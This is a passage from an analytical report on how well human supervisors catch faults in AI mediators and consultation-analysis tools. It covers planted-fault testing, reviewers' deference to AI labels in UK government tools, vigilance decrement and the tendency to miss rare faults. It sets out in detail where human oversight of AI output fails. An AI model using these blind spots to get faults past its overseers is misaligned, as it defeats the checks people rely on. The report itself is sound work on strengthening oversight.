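With r = 10, the more suspicious supervisor now removes more of the harm than the original one, about 63% compared with about 54%. The two supervisors remove equal shares when r is about 4. The original supervisor's break-even fault rate also falls, to about one draft in 1,100.

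Preventing one grave fault can justify many needless edits. If the fault would do 100 units of harm and one needless edit in ten does one unit, preventing it outweighs almost 1,000 needless edits. Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their AI overseers. When half the recommendations were wrong, the extra suspicion was worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 2% were wrong, the same hit and false alarm rates would require a ratio of more than 700.

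An average hit rate can also hide a failure to catch the worst faults. Suppose 19 of the 20 faults do one unit of harm each and the last does 100. A supervisor who catches every kind of fault 70% of the time removes about 52% of the total harm. If they catch the most harmful kind only 10% of the time, their overall hit rate is still 67%, but they remove less than 12% of the harm. An organisation should therefore measure hit rates separately for the faults it fears most.

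### Why agreement with the AI does not measure the hit rate

An organisation that uses approval before release will have a record of how often its supervisors approved the AI's drafts. A supervisor who approves every draft without reading it has an approval rate of 100% and a hit rate of zero, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that the AI and the supervisor are both doing well.

The supervisor in the original example flags 63 of the 1,000 drafts and so agrees with the AI 93.7% of the time. Someone who flagged 63 drafts at random would have the same agreement rate but would catch only one or two of the 20 faults. Accuracy is not a much better measure. The supervisor in the example is right on 94.5% of drafts, while a supervisor who approves everything is right on 98%, because 98% of the drafts are sound.

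*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two designs of a decision-support AI can produce the same accuracy and the same agreement with the AI but differ in how much evidence people want before they act. To tell such designs apart, researchers need to know which outputs were faulty.

### Testing a supervisor with planted faults

The most direct way to measure how many faults a supervisor catches is to plant some. The organisation takes sound drafts, inserts known faults into some of them, mixes them all with the supervisor's ordinary work and counts how many the supervisor flags. If the supervisor approves drafts before release, software can restore the original draft after the supervisor has decided, so a planted fault never reaches a group. Live monitoring is harder to test safely because participants see the mediator's messages as soon as it sends them, so the organisation can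 use recorded or simulated discussions instead.

Natural faults are usually too rare to show how often a supervisor catches errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one invented detail, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who worked with that draft removed it. This is reassuring, but it is little evidence of how often they would catch a different error.

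The number of planted faults determines how precise the estimate is. If a supervisor catches 14 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for their hit rate runs from about 46% to 88%, which is too wide to be of much use. If they catch 70 out of 100, it runs from about 60% to 79%. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is

n = 1.96² × h × (1 − h) / m²

where m is the acceptable margin of error. With h = 70%, a margin of ten percentage points takes about 81 planted faults and a margin of five takes about 323.

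The false alarm rate needs a more precise estimate than the hit rate, because the formula multiplies it by the large number of sound drafts. In the worked example, a one-point error in the hit rate changes the net share of harm removed by 0.8 points, while the same error in the false alarm rate changes it by 4.9. Ordinary work supplies plenty of sound drafts for this estimate. The organisation can have someone thoroughly check the drafts that the supervisor flagged and count how many were fine. With 100 planted faults and about 1,000 sound drafts, the estimated net share of 31% would have a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, even if p, s and q were known exactly.

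To estimate p, the organisation can thoroughly audit a random sample of drafts. Lijo uses the standard rule that, to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below some level, the number of audited drafts must be about three divided by that level, and none can contain an error. Showing that the fault rate is below the 0.9% break-even point would take about 340 error-free drafts. To estimate s and q, someone can compare the drafts before and after the supervisor's changes.

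A good test includes different kinds of faults, especially omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best reviewer may have caught more errors only because it flagged more passages. A tester could plant similar errors in a group statement by deleting one participant's objection, swapping two people's positions, or adding a claim that nobody made.

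Biro and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained an error. 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so only 25% to 35% noticed and fixed it. That share corresponds to h·s in the formula, not to h alone. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Many of them therefore edited a faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit doesn't prove a hit. The study covered only four errors, and the results could be quite different for others.

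Human review can also work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that when clinicians edited draft notes from speech-recognition software, clinically significant errors fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. The clinicians presumably knew what the notes should contain, and errors were so common that they had good reason to look for them.

The share of faults a supervisor catches in a test depends heavily on how often faults occur in it. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target in images. They missed 7% of targets when the target appeared in half the images, and 30% when it appeared in 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes such misses mainly to a shift in criterion, meaning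 that people become less willing to report a target, rather than to a loss of sensitivity. A supervisor who catches 93% of faults in a test where half the drafts are faulty may therefore catch far fewer at work if faults are rarer there, although they will probably also raise fewer false alarms. Hit rates can also fall during a long shift.

Planting many faults in ordinary work also changes the behaviour that the organisation is trying to measure. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers searched for simulated tumours that appeared in 4% of images. In one condition, extra images with a planted target raised the share to 44%. The hit rate and false alarm rate were both higher than when two people checked each image, while sensitivity was about the same. Only 13 or 14 people did the initial searching in each condition, but the result fits the larger body of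 work on rare targets.

It is therefore best to plant faults at close to their natural rate, which takes many drafts. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reported invented details in one draft in 50. At that rate, planting 100 faults would take 5,000 drafts. Reading that many initial statements like the Habermas Machine's would take nearly 160 hours. A team of supervisors could share the work over several months, but the result would then describe the team's average rather than any one person.

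Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see cost as the main drawback of testing supervisors empirically. A checklist is cheaper and covers items such as whether the supervisor has been trained and whether there is a stop button, but a supervisor could satisfy every item and still miss most faults. They suggest combining the two, for example by running a test when the checklist leaves doubts. For a mediator used on serious disputes, it seems worth running at least one test of 80 to 100 planted faults before relying on the supervisor.

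### What experiments on people and AI have found

A supervisor is worth having if the AI and the supervisor together do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The experiments provided 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

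On average, human-AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference. In both, the AI was right 73% of the time. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%. People alone classified bird images with 81% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 90%. If all errors are equally harmful, adding a person increased the harm by about 15% in the first task and removed about 63% of it in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.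 People's tendency to defer to the AI, or to ignore it, also affects how much harm they remove.

The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did somewhat better when creating content such as text or images (g = 0.19), although that gain was not statistically significant on its own. Showing people the AI's confidence or explanation made no significant difference.

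Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but newer systems show the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI, and its October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each automated stage, so some errors may remain.

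These averages apply only loosely to supervising mediators. Results varied widely between experiments in both analyses. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. This resembles approval before release, but most of the tasks had a right answer. The studies also measured average performance, so they can't show whether people prevented rare, serious errors. A supervisor who makes the typical group statement slightly worse could still be worth having if they prevent an occasional disaster.

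Still, the difference between the two kinds of task is a reason for caution in mediation. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of amateur human mediators, so a supervisor with similar skills who rewrites statements to their own taste will probably make them worse. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding was exploratory. In mediation, the supervisor could leave the wording to the AI and check for specific faults that they are better placed to recognise, such as a breach of confidence or a mistake about local facts.

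## Approving AI text before it counts

A supervisor who must approve AI text before its release can correct faults before anyone relies on it. This helps only if supervisors judge the text for themselves. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the UK government, where officials check how AI tools have sorted replies to public consultations.

A consultation is related to mediation but differs in that people send in their views separately and a minister makes the decision. The officials' task is still close to that of someone supervising an AI mediator, who also has to compare an AI's account of people's opinions with what they wrote.

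### Approval in mediation and arbitration

In LLMediator, a 2023 prototype built on the now outdated GPT-4, the parties to a dispute argue by text chat with a human mediator present. The mediator can ask the AI to draft a message based on the conversation so far, then send the draft, edit it or discard it. The parties see no AI text unless the mediator sends it.

The mediator who approves each draft has followed the whole dispute and would otherwise have had to write the message, so they are well placed to judge it. They also decide when to request a draft, so drafts never arrive faster than they can read them. But every dispute still needs its own human mediator, which removes much of the AI's cost advantage.

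Arbitration is related to mediation, but an arbitrator decides the dispute instead of helping the parties settle it themselves. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The AI first summarises the parties' claims and arguments, and the parties check the summary. The AI then analyses the merits. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, changes it where necessary and issues the award as their own decision.

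The parties' check catches omissions that supervisors easily miss. A builder who argued that bad weather caused a delay will notice if the summary leaves out the weather. Because the check comes before the analysis, the correction can carry through to everything that follows. However, the builder has little reason to object if the summary makes their case sound stronger than it was.

The arbitrator's check is harder to assess. Arbitrators can return to the original documents, but they may read the AI's analysis before forming their own view. AAA-ICDR doesn't appear to have published figures on how often arbitrators change the analysis or how often they should have changed it.

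### How officials review Consult and CAT

The UK government has two similar tools for analysing consultations. The government's Incubator for AI built Consult, and the Department for Transport built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute. Both use LLMs to list themes for each question and then label every response with the themes it mentions. Officials can review the work after each step.

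The first review matters most, because the AI cannot count an opinion that has no theme on the list. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes this review in a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials read the AI's proposed themes, along with a longer list from an earlier stage and some example responses. They suggested changes, and an engineer kept revising the list until everyone agreed. For example, they split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each.

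The officials found this exhausting. Each round was as hard as the one before, and they felt the themes had to be perfect because nobody could edit them after sign-off. The team first gave them three example responses per theme, then ten when they asked for more.

CAT's reviewers also read a random sample of the responses themselves and must write a comment justifying each theme on the final list. In the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), users reported spending an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses, ranging from 45 minutes to five hours. They often wanted to talk to a colleague before changing a theme.

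The second review covers the labels. A Consult reviewer sees one response at a time beside the list of themes, with the AI's choices already ticked. The reviewer ticks or unticks themes and saves the result.

### What the Scottish reviewers changed

Six officials divided the Scottish responses among themselves and checked all the AI's labels. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each response and left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses. In the rest, they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times.

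Many of the responses were short, which helps explain the 23-second review time. Responses reviewed in 20 to 30 seconds averaged 48 words, which take about 12 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. That left the reviewer roughly 8 to 18 seconds to check a list of 10 to 18 themes. Reviewers spent longer on longer responses and on those where they made more changes, so they were clearly not just clicking through.

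The reviewers also caught points that were missing from the list of themes, which the AI almost never did. Both could label such responses "Other", but the AI used the label 47 times and the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the AI's "No reason given" label because they had found a reason in the response.

Some of these corrections were mistakes. Reviewers told Makinson and colleagues that they sometimes used "Other" because they had overlooked a theme on the list or wanted somewhere to put negative comments. When they went back to the remaining cases, they often found that the AI's original long list had included the missing theme. The officials had lost it when they shortened the list, so the second review was partly correcting errors made in the first. They concluded that they should have trusted the AI's themes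 more and changed them less.

The corrections also changed the ranking of themes. On average, themes moved by about one place or less, and Makinson and colleagues describe the effect as negligible. But on four of the six questions, one theme moved four or five places, and on the question they use as their illustration, the most common theme changed. The AI found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277. After review, A had 250 and B had 329. An official relying on the AI's unreviewed figures would have reported a different main public concern.

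This is good evidence that review helps, but it doesn't show how many faults remained, because each response had only one reviewer and nobody rechecked the 60% of labels that reviewers left unchanged. Some of those labels may have been right, and others may have been wrong but accepted by the reviewer. Planting faults, or having people label the same responses without seeing the AI's answer, would help to distinguish correct labels from missed errors.

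### Agreement with people who have not seen the AI's answer

The Department for Transport did something close to this with CAT. In its blind design, people labelled responses without seeing CAT's labels. In its non-blind design, social researchers saw CAT's labels and changed any they disagreed with. The department compared CAT's original labels with the human labels in each design. These comparisons are the closest thing available to a measurement of how strongly an AI's answer influences a reviewer.

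It used three related scores. Recall is the share of the human's labels that the AI also gave. Precision is the share of the AI's labels that the human also gave. Suppose a person labels a comment on driving tests "cost", "waiting times" and "fraud", and the AI labels it "cost" and "waiting times". The AI's recall is two thirds, because it missed one of three labels, and its precision is 1, because it added nothing the person had left out. F1 combines the two:

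F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 0.8. A score of 1 means the two sets of labels are identical, and 0 means they share no labels. The department calculated precision, recall and F1 for each response and then averaged them, so its average F1 differs slightly from the F1 calculated from the average precision and recall.

| Comparison of CAT's labels with people's | Blind | Non-blind |
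|---|---|---|
| Questions | 11 | 7 |
| Responses | 9,098 | 720 |
| Precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Almost all of the difference is in precision. In the average response, people who labeled without seeing CAT's labels left out about 29% of the labels CAT gave, while researchers who could see CAT's labels removed only about 4%. If the two groups of responses were alike, this would mean reviewers were accepting many labels they would not have given themselves.

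One possible reason is deference, which laboratory experiments have found in other tasks, but there are innocent explanations too. A person choosing from a list of twenty themes can easily miss one that a response mentions in passing, and a reviewer who sees it already ticked may rightly leave it. Many responses can also be labelled in more than one defensible way. If someone writes that they can't start a new job because they have waited months for a driving test, "waiting times" clearly applies, and "effect on employment" arguably does. A careful person might not add the second label, but a careful reviewer might still keep it because it is reasonable.

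### How much of the difference is deference

The two designs had no questions in common, so some of the difference must come from the material. Crowd workers recruited online did the labelling for eight of the eleven blind questions, while government social researchers did it for all seven non-blind ones. CAT applied themes that people had written in the blind design, but mostly its own themes, with changes from reviewers, in the non-blind design. The department had also upgraded the models before six of the seven non-blind questions. All of these differences would probably raise CAT's score in the non-blind design, so the effect of seeing its labels is probably smaller than the gap of 0.18.

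The evaluation allows a slightly fairer comparison, using only the three blind questions that the department's own researchers labelled. CAT's F1 scores on these were 0.86, 0.90 and 0.71, an average of 0.82, which reduces the gap from 0.18 to 0.11.

Results from the same three questions suggest that people are drawn to an existing answer, whoever gave it. Two researchers separately labelled 50 responses to one question, and their kappa was 0.77. To save time on the other two questions, each researcher labelled one and then reviewed a tenth of the other's work. Their agreement score on these was 0.99. These questions may have been easier, since CAT also agreed with the researchers more on them. But the researchers' agreement rose without any AI involved, so a human colleague's draft may need the same caution as a machine's.

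One other question had both kinds of comparison, and it came from a transport survey of residents of Kharkiv, Ukraine, on which the department used CAT. On a sample of 50 responses, two people agreed on 91% of labels (counting both themes given and themes left out), while CAT and a reviewer who had seen its answer agreed on 98%.

Even a perfect AI would probably have agreed with the reviewer less often than CAT did. If the two people worked separately and made mistakes at the same rate, each would have to be wrong on about 4.7% of labels for them to disagree on 9%. A perfect AI would then agree with each person about 95% of the time. CAT's 98% agreement suggests that seeing its labels changed what the reviewer chose. However, the sample is small, and the argument fails if one of the two people was much more careful than the other. The change may also have been for the better, if CAT's labels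 reminded the reviewer of themes they would have missed.

So reviewers probably did move towards CAT's answer, but these figures can't establish how far they moved or how often moving was a mistake.

Reviewers don't always accept an AI's labels. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, including responses submitted through a campaign website. In the first phase, two reviewers separately checked the labels Consult gave each of these campaign responses. Consult's F1 scores against the two reviewers were only about 0.46 and 0.42, so they must have changed many of the labels. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each response, and the score rose to about 0.86. Experts had given further feedback on the main consultation's themes between the two phases, so better themes may explain the rise. But nobody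 measured how well two reviewers agreed in the second phase, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to Consult.

The same problem affects the main result of that evaluation. 125 reviewers checked 87,738 responses, spending a median of 19 seconds on each. Consult's F1 score against a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers, and the Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. But the 0.710 comes from the first phase and the 0.816 from the second, after the experts' feedback. Reviewers in both phases had also seen Consult's labels, so neither score shows how people would have labelled the responses without them.

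*Consult*, a transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports a weaker result from an earlier test. Two policy advisers identified the themes in 200 responses to each of three questions, and a senior adviser then decided the right answers. The AI matched the senior adviser's themes for 62% of responses, compared with 70% to 73% for the two advisers. The test used GPT-4o, which is now old, so current tools may well do better.

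### Missing themes and the size of the sample

CAT's recall for the list of themes shows a similar gap between blind and non-blind results. When people drew up their own lists, CAT found 75% of their themes (124 out of 165). When reviewers started from CAT's list and corrected it, the original contained 90% of the 480 themes they ended up with, and reviewers added the other 10%.

The blind design's lists included rare themes, which are harder to find, while the 90% figure covers only the main ones. An LLM decided whether each of CAT's themes matched a human one, and it sometimes made mistakes. One consultation, on a national transport strategy, appears in both designs. CAT's recall there averaged 75% on three questions in the blind design and was 84% across nineteen questions in the non-blind one.

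In two of the later consultations, reviewers added no main themes, although they reworded or removed up to 10% of CAT's themes. The department attributes this to improvements in CAT, which may be right. But omissions are hard to notice, so recall could reach 100% either because the list was complete or because nobody saw what was missing.

Reading a random sample of responses is a sensible way to find missing themes. The department built a calculator for working out how many responses reviewers should read. In its example, a consultation has 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each of which appears in at least 5% of responses. A random sample of 120 is enough to be 95% confident that every theme appears at least once. If reviewers find new themes in the sample, they should keep reading until they stop finding new ones.

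The calculation depends heavily on the 5%. The probability that a random sample of n responses misses a theme completely is

(1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of responses that mention it. This is accurate as long as the sample is a small part of the total. With n = 120, this is about 0.2% for a theme that appears in 5% of responses, but about 30% for one that appears in 1%. In a consultation with 5,000 responses, 1% is 50 people. To be 95% confident of seeing their theme once, a reviewer would have to read about 300 responses. For a point that only five people made, the sample would have to be too large for this formula, but an exact calculation gives about 2,250, nearly half of all the responses. Even then, the reviewer would still have to recognise the point when they saw it.

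To address this, CAT produces a separate list of rare themes, which the department calls golden insights. Reviewers can check whether the listed themes are real and relevant, but they can learn almost nothing from a sample of 120 responses about which rare themes are missing. A supervisor of an AI mediator for a group of 1,000 would face the same problem if they read only a sample, since the most important objection might come from one person.

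### Making the second review optional

After these results, the Department for Transport decided that officials must still review CAT's themes but need not formally review its labels. It argued that an official's time is better spent on the themes, since every label depends on them. It also said that exact percentages mean little because people choose whether to answer consultations, and that departmental guidance prefers phrases like "a dominant view was". Another reason was that officials read many responses when they pick quotations for the final report.

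These arguments are reasonable, and the blind results support them to some extent. CAT's ranking of themes by frequency correlated at 0.86 with the human ranking. The non-blind F1 of 0.93 is weaker support because it comes from people who had seen CAT's answer.

The department also relies on confidence intervals to show how uncertain the percentages are, but these don't cover labelling mistakes. The software draws 1,000 random samples from CAT's own labels and measures how much each theme's share varies between them. This captures the effect of chance on who responded. If CAT applies a label too readily, the same mistake carries into all 1,000 samples, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake.

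The blind results suggest that this error could be much larger than the interval. The ratio of CAT's labels to people's equals recall divided by precision. With recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.71, the ratio is about 1.27, so CAT would give roughly 27% more labels than people do. A theme that people found in 20% of responses might then appear in about 25% of CAT's. On a question with 25,600 responses, the average for the driving test consultation, the interval would extend only about half a percentage point either way. The 27% is approximate because it uses averages across responses, and some of the extra labels may be correct. Still, an official who reads "25%, plus or minus 0.5" would think the figure is more accurate than it is.

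CAT can't simply direct reviewers to its doubtful labels either. The department hoped to identify them from the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, but these were close to 100% for every label tested, including ones that people judged wrong. A more promising idea, which the department has yet to try, is to flag responses that several models label differently.

### What 22 hours of checking covered

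The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, received more than 50,000 responses to its 2025 call for evidence. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted them into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results.

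The experts checked a sample of the responses. Reading every one would have meant spending about 1.6 seconds on each, which is impossible. The Independent Water Commission (2025) explains that an evaluation compared Consult with human reviewers on a sample of responses. At the Scottish reviewers' median pace, 22 hours is enough for about 3,400 checks, or 1,700 responses if two people check each one. The true number is probably lower, because long responses pull the average time above the median.

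By the commission's own count, 48,345 of the 50,114 responses came through four campaigns, which also makes the total less daunting. One campaign's 970 responses all followed the same template. Policy experts in the commission separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organisations, which seems a sensible division of work. A simple random sample of all the responses would be a poor check, because about 965 in every 1,000 would come from campaigns. A reviewer should sample the campaign and non-campaign responses separately.

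The government's announcement also states that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's list of its evaluations, explains that 83% is the share of responses for which at least one reviewer gave exactly the same themes as Consult. Consult therefore had two chances to match, while each group had only one.

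A third group of people would have had the same advantage. If it agreed with each of the other two groups 55% of the time, it would match at least one of them on 55% to 77.5% of responses, depending on how the agreements overlapped. The fair comparison for Consult is the share of responses that reviewers left unchanged, which *Insights* gives as 64% to 69%. That is still higher than 55%, but by 9 to 14 percentage points rather than 28.

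Assume that both groups checked the same responses, and that one left 64% of Consult's answers unchanged and the other 69%. At least one group matched Consult on 83% of responses, so both matched it on 64 + 69 − 83 = 50%. On another 83 − 50 = 33%, one group accepted Consult's answer and the other changed it. Whether an answer was corrected therefore depended a good deal on who checked it.

The two groups gave identical themes for 55% of responses. By the same calculation, both left Consult's answer alone for 50% of responses and made the same correction for only about 5%. Because both groups started from Consult's suggestions, they may have agreed more often than two people would without any AI. That would favour Consult, since the human standard it has to meet would be even lower. But because of that shared starting point, the groups' agreement can't count as independent confirmation that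 Consult was right.

### Blind review of a random sample

Having people label a random sample without seeing the AI's answer would settle most of these questions. To also measure how much the AI's labels influence reviewers, the organisers should take responses from a single consultation, with one list of themes, and split them at random into two halves. The same reviewers should label both halves, seeing the AI's labels for only one. Any difference in agreement with the AI that is too large to be chance would then be due to seeing its labels. The comparison between CAT's two designs could not establish this.

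This would not take long. Suppose reviewers leave 73% of the AI's answers unchanged when they can see them, as in the benefits consultation, but would give identical answers for only 60% without seeing them. The organisers would need about 200 responses in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In the DSIT test, people took about six hours to label a sample of 600 responses, or 36 seconds per response if that is one person's time. At that pace, 400 responses would take four hours. At the 96 seconds per response that CAT's users spent reviewing themes, they would take almost 11 hours. Either would fit within the water review's 22 hours.

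When the AI and a blind reviewer disagree, the reviewer may be the one who is wrong, or both answers may be defensible. A third person can judge these cases without knowing which answer is the AI's. If the AI and the reviewer agreed on 60% of 200 blind responses, there would be 80 cases to judge, which would take less than three hours at two minutes each. The result would show how often the AI makes real mistakes. Repeating the exercise on the other half, where the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, would show how many such mistakes the reviewer misses.

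A sample of 200 is still too small to find rare faults, and it doesn't protect people whose responses fall outside it. If even one misreported opinion would be serious, as it might be in a dispute between five colleagues, someone has to check every text.

Blind review would work differently for a group statement, because there is no list of themes to tick. Before opening the AI's draft, the supervisor could read the participants' opinions and list the points a fair statement must include, such as each person's main objection. They could then compare the draft with their list. If writing the list took five minutes, doing it for a random tenth of statements would add an average of half a minute per statement. For some of these, a second supervisor should write a separate list, so that the organisers know how much two people differ before they blame the AI for leaving something out.

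## Watching live discussions and stepping in

In live monitoring, participants usually see a faulty message as soon as the supervisor does. The supervisor can still limit the harm, but must be watching the right group and quickly notice the fault, understand what the group is doing, decide whether to act, and then correct the AI or take over from it.

Most of the evidence on these steps comes from studies of radar operators, control rooms and laboratory searches. Several experiments have compared AI mediators with human ones, so the evidence on whether a human takeover would help is more direct.

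### How many groups one person can watch

If the AI posts once a minute in each group and reading a post in context takes ten seconds, one person can read the posts of at most six groups, with no time left to act on them. If that person spent two minutes correcting a fault in one group, ten posts in the other five would go unread.

Delays start well before six groups, because posts tend to arrive in bunches. If they arrive at random, the average time a post waits before the supervisor starts reading it is

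wait = ρ × t / (2 × (1 − ρ))

where t is the reading time and ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that reading takes up. With three groups, ρ is 50% and the average wait is five seconds. With four groups the wait is ten seconds, and with five it is 25. Three or four groups is therefore a more realistic limit, and even that assumes the supervisor rarely has to intervene.

Ten seconds per post may also be too short. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, the LLM facilitator's messages averaged 79 words, which take about 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. It posted every 90 seconds, so a supervisor watching four groups would spend almost 90% of the time reading its messages and have hardly any left to compare them with what the participants wrote.

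Some errors happen too late to correct before the discussion ends. When the facilitator in the charity experiment misread Swan's proposal, only four seconds were left. A live supervisor could have helped only if the organisers had allowed corrections after the discussion ended.

Reading everything can also be frustrating. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an LLM's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure how many errors anyone caught, and the participants worked on paper, so supervising a live discussion could be quite different.

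### How attention fades

Research on fading attention began during the Second World War. British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. The longer they watched, the more signals they missed, even though they were well trained and had every reason to pay attention. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

In Mackworth's clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on monitoring, their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

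The size of the fall in detection varies. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of 75 years of research on the subject, compares results from three laboratories. In one, people detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, detection fell from around 70% to just over 50%.

Watching several displays can make people miss more signals, but the evidence is mixed. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once began to miss more signals almost immediately. In other experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their detection declined little or not at all, although they missed a fair number of signals throughout. A supervisor watching several groups might therefore perform at a steady but mediocre level, which would be hard to notice without planted faults.

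Psychologists still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. People may become worse at telling signals from noise (lower sensitivity), want more evidence before they report a signal (a stricter criterion), or stop paying attention for a while. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.73.

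Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many such results could be artefacts. In most modern experiments, people raise almost no false alarms. If they then become stricter about what they report, their hit rate falls but their false alarm rate can hardly fall any further, so the calculation wrongly shows a loss of sensitivity.

To test this, the researchers asked people to watch for words that name four-legged animals, and gave one group some misleading words for other animals. They compared responses to the targets and the misleading words, and found that people had become stricter about what they counted as a target but had not lost sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from other words. Other psychologists have criticised their argument for ignoring much of the earlier research. A 2021 experiment found evidence of all three causes, while a later reanalysis of a large data set found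 lapses of attention but no loss of sensitivity.

The cause of the extra misses matters because a stricter criterion, unlike a lapse of attention, can also prevent needless interventions. People often start a watch expecting more signals than there are, then adjust their expectations. When faults are rare, a supervisor should want more evidence before interrupting a group, so some extra misses may be worth accepting to avoid needless interruptions.

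A group discussion is more interesting than a clock face, which may well slow the decline in vigilance. But a supervisor who is interested in the argument can still skim the AI's summaries of it, especially after an hour of finding nothing wrong with them.

### Why people miss rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even at the start of a session. This low-prevalence effect appeared in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues described earlier.

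Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), replicated the effect but disputed its cause. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool, such as a hammer, among photographs of up to 18 objects. Half of the participants had a key that let them reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half the images contained one, 19% when one in ten did, and 31% when one in 50 did. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10%.

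This suggests that in many of the misses, people had seen the tool but were so used to answering "no" that they pressed the wrong key. However, in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still missed many rare targets in a harder search of simulated luggage, even when they could correct themselves.

It is also unclear how far the effect applies to careful professional work. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per image on average, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large study of radiologists that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes a study that found an effect among professionals reading mammograms. It suggests that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening, and that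 people can't overcome the effect just by reminding themselves that the task matters.

A supervisor reading AI posts at ten seconds each is somewhere between these two cases, with some time to think about each post but not much. Rarity also reduces effort, not only willingness to report. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, explains that people who rarely find a target also seem to give up each search sooner, which for a supervisor would mean skimming the posts.

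The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. This is worrying for mediation because the worst faults are probably among the rarest. Suppose an AI mediator writes a clumsy summary in one post out of 50 but breaks a confidence in only one out of 10,000. A supervisor who reads three posts a minute would see a clumsy summary about every 17 minutes and a breach of confidence about once in 56 hours. Practice at spotting clumsy summaries may do little to prepare the supervisor to notice a breach of confidence.

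### Understanding the group well enough to take over

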